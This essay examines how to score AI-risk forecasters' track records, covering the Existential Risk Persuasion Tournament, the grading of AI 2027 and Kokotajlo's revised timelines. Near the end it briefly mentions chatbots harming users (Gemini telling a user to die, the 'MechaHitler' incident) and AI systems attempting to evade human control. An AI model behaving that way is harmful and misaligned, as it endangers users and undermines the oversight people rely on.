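Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, wants people to judge warnings by scoring a person's or movement's predictions together. She argues that if a wolf attack would do a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. Scoring should be fairer than ridiculing whoever gave the last failed warning, and it would stop careless alarmists from excusing any number of failures by saying each event was unlikely.

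Her proposal works better for movements than for individuals. Suppose a movement has issued warnings about 200 independent risks, giving each a 5% chance of causing a disaster. It should expect ten disasters if its estimates are right and one if the true risks are 0.5%, so the total would usually show which figure was closer. But the total wouldn't show which members had good judgement, and a movement's warnings are rarely independent. If they all assume that AI will improve quickly, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

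Somebody also has to decide in advance which statements count as warnings. Otherwise critics will remember the failures and supporters the successes.

Another difficulty is that a good warning can prevent the event it describes. As one reader of Grace's essay pointed out, people who don't know this will think the warner cried wolf. Suppose the 42 disasters each had a 5% chance of happening if nobody acted, and warnings prevented half of those that would otherwise have occurred. On average, the record would then favour a forecast of 5% over one of 0.5% by less than 2 to 1. To avoid penalising useful warnings, organisers would have to ask for the probability of disaster if nobody responded, and then somehow judge what would have happened.

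Another reader objected that the person who gives a warning may not be the one harmed if it is false. A shepherd who would lose a hundred times as much to a wolf as he would by answering an alarm should respond to any risk above 1%. If his neighbours would lose only ten times as much, they should respond only to risks above 10%. Even if his alarms are perfectly calibrated at 5%, it makes sense for him to keep giving them and for his neighbours to ignore them. The reader worried that after twenty false alarms nobody would respond to the next one, even if there was a wolf.

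A good record can't resolve this, because the neighbours already believe the shepherd but don't think a 5% risk is worth getting up for. He could help by stating the probability each time, so that they could save their effort for larger risks, or by paying them for their trouble. Similarly, people who agree that an AI risk is 5% may disagree about whether it justifies precautions.

Government intelligence analysts have a similar problem. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how critics blame analysts both for missing threats and for predicting ones that never appear. They recommend that political opponents agree on measures of accuracy before the next failure, so that neither side can dismiss an inconvenient estimate as politically motivated. Companies and campaigners who disagree about AI could do the same.

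### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI.

| Result that AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
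| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these four results favours the experts over the superforecasters by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying these ratios would give about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but the results all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

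Participants overestimated progress on climate, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. For example, machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat a formula that predicted no change. Many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events, and most of those events didn't happen. A track record that covers only a few quiet years can therefore make people who assume little will change look like better forecasters than they are.

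Forecasters who expected very fast progress made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, described how AI might take over programming and then quickly become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

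One of their biggest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. They had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. Their forecast of OpenAI's annualised revenue was closer. They had predicted $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.

People who grade their own predictions can be generous. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose a less flattering method, averaging their results by category because almost half of the individual predictions were about computing power. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, both higher than the grade they reported. One reader still complained that they had never defined "frequently" when they predicted that companies would frequently update their models. Another had privately guessed 75–80% but thought the lower grade was fair.

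The grade also can't show whether the forecasters' probabilities were good, because a scenario describes one possible future without giving its probability. Slower progress would count heavily against them if they had given *AI 2027* a 90% chance of being roughly right, but hardly at all if they had given it 20%.

Other people who use AI forecasts have started keeping similar scores. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as still open and two as too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the standards later.

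Forecasters who expected fast progress have also sometimes been too cautious. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that participants in a 2025 survey predicted a top AI score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, when the actual figure was 81%, but underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

### Kokotajlo's record

Kokotajlo made his name with predictions he published before he worked in the industry. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. *Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post on a blog whose author helped write the AI 2027 scenario, says a reader who didn't know when the 2021 forecast was written could mistake it for a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the previous four years.

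According to the same post, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote the forecast and limited how far he could speculate in public. He had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but it didn't appear until after he left. If this account is right, his record helped him get a job that kept him from publishing the sequel. He still gave his 70% estimate while he worked there, perhaps because a single percentage revealed less about the company's plans than a detailed scenario would have.

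Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February 2026 that during 2025 they had come to expect advanced AI to arrive later. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project had published an explanation of how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings", so the group evidently thought people were misreading the changes.

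Supporters and critics can disagree about whether the later dates show honest updating or a failed prediction. We should expect some delay even from a forecaster who never changes her mind. Suppose she always thinks that AI has a 20% chance of automating coding in any given year. Her median date is always about three years away, so it becomes a year later for every year in which AI doesn't automate coding.

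Someone who is simply wrong would show the same pattern, but that becomes harder to excuse the longer it lasts. If she was right about the 20% a year, there was only an 11% chance that ten years would pass without the event. Kokotajlo's revisions covered one year, which is much too short to tell. He and Lifland had also learned something new, because they now thought AI had been speeding up research in early 2025 by less than they had assumed.

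A later date also doesn't imply a smaller danger. Kokotajlo could move his forecast for the automation of coding from 2027 to 2029 and keep his p(doom) at 70%, unless he thought the extra two years would help people make AI safe.

### Punishing people who change their minds

If readers treat every revision as an admission of failure, forecasters have a reason to defend old numbers. The 1989 experiment offers some evidence of how this might happen. People who had already stated a position and expected to justify it wrote down simpler thoughts than people who had stated one anonymously, and they concentrated on reasons why they were right. But they received no new evidence and weren't asked to revise their positions, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have refused.

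Tetlock's political experts got new evidence when their predictions failed, and he compared how far they changed their beliefs with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. According to LeCompte's review of the book, *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs made only 19% of the required change after being wrong, and foxes made 59%. If the evidence should have moved an expert from 80% to 50%, a typical hedgehog would have moved to about 74% and a typical fox to about 62%.

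After being right, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change to their beliefs, so they could update when the news was flattering. Many experts explained their failures by saying they had been nearly right, or wrong only about the timing. Fear of looking foolish could produce this pattern, but so could sincere faith in a theory.

In Tetlock's tournaments, people who frequently updated their forecasts tended to be more accurate, so readers who punish revisions are probably punishing the better forecasters.

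Organisers can reward forecasters for revising their forecasts by scoring them on every day that a question is open, as Tetlock's tournaments did. Suppose a forecaster has been reporting 20%, and new evidence convinces her that the probability is 60%. If she keeps reporting 20%, she expects a Brier loss of 0.40 for each remaining day. If she switches to 60%, she expects a loss of 0.24. She therefore has a reason to switch immediately, even though everyone can see that she was wrong. A journalist who quotes only her first forecast gives her no such reason to revise it.

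### From benchmarks to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who did well on the resolved questions were roughly as worried about extinction as the rest, so we can't use short-run accuracy to decide which of them to believe.

This need not conflict with Tetlock's earlier finding that experts who did well on short-term political questions also did well on longer-term ones and on subjects outside their own field. Those longer-term forecasts had resolved, so he could check them. In the 2022 tournament, the institute could only compare people's accuracy with their beliefs about the future. The differences in accuracy between groups of participants were also small, so any correlation would be hard to detect, and only some of the 38 questions were about AI.

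Benchmarks also test only part of the argument that AI could cause extinction. Suppose two forecasters each put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at 50%. One thinks such an AI would have a 2% chance of causing extinction and the other thinks 40%, so their overall estimates are 1% and 20%. If progress convinces both that powerful AI is certain, their estimates rise to 2% and 40%. Both have learned they were wrong about how fast AI would progress, but they still disagree just as much about how dangerous it would be.

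The superforecasters in the tournament still thought extinction unlikely when the organisers asked them to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. Their errors about AI progress are a reason to distrust their timelines, but timelines don't explain most of their disagreement with worried experts.

Forecasts of harmful behaviour by AI systems would be more informative. *AI 2027* predicted that no incident in 2025 would be as extreme as the one in which Google's Gemini told a user to die, unless users deliberately provoked it. Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that the "MechaHitler" incident, which users had only partly provoked, might prove this wrong. A single chatbot incident is very weak evidence about extinction, but a few hundred forecasts about accidents and attempts to evade human control would at least test beliefs about danger as well as the speed of AI progress.

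More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

### Does a record make dissent safer?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a good record makes AI researchers more willing to publish an unpopular estimate. Kokotajlo published his most celebrated forecast before he had a record to protect him, so his case isn't evidence that it does. His later success gave journalists and readers a reason to pay attention, but he might have been just as outspoken without it.

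A good track record doesn't even guarantee attention. One reader of Grace's essay was surprised that people who had made millions of dollars betting correctly on military events didn't seem to have become sought-after consultants. This could be reasonable, since a trader who is right about a secret operation may have been told about it.

A good record could also have unwelcome effects. It may encourage some people to exaggerate, as it may have done with established economic forecasters, and make others more cautious because they have a reputation to lose. A superforecaster who privately thinks the extinction risk is 30% might keep quiet so that nobody questions her judgement on other subjects.

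Researchers could study this with forecasters who have just finished a tournament. Each forecaster would estimate the same AI risk twice, first anonymously and then for publication under their own name. A random half would know that their tournament scores would appear beside their names. If the good forecasters in that half published numbers closer to their private ones than equally good forecasters in the other half did, showing the scores would have made it easier for them to disagree. If the published numbers were no closer to the private ones, but readers trusted unpopular estimates more when they could see a good score, showing the scores would only have helped good forecasters to be believed.
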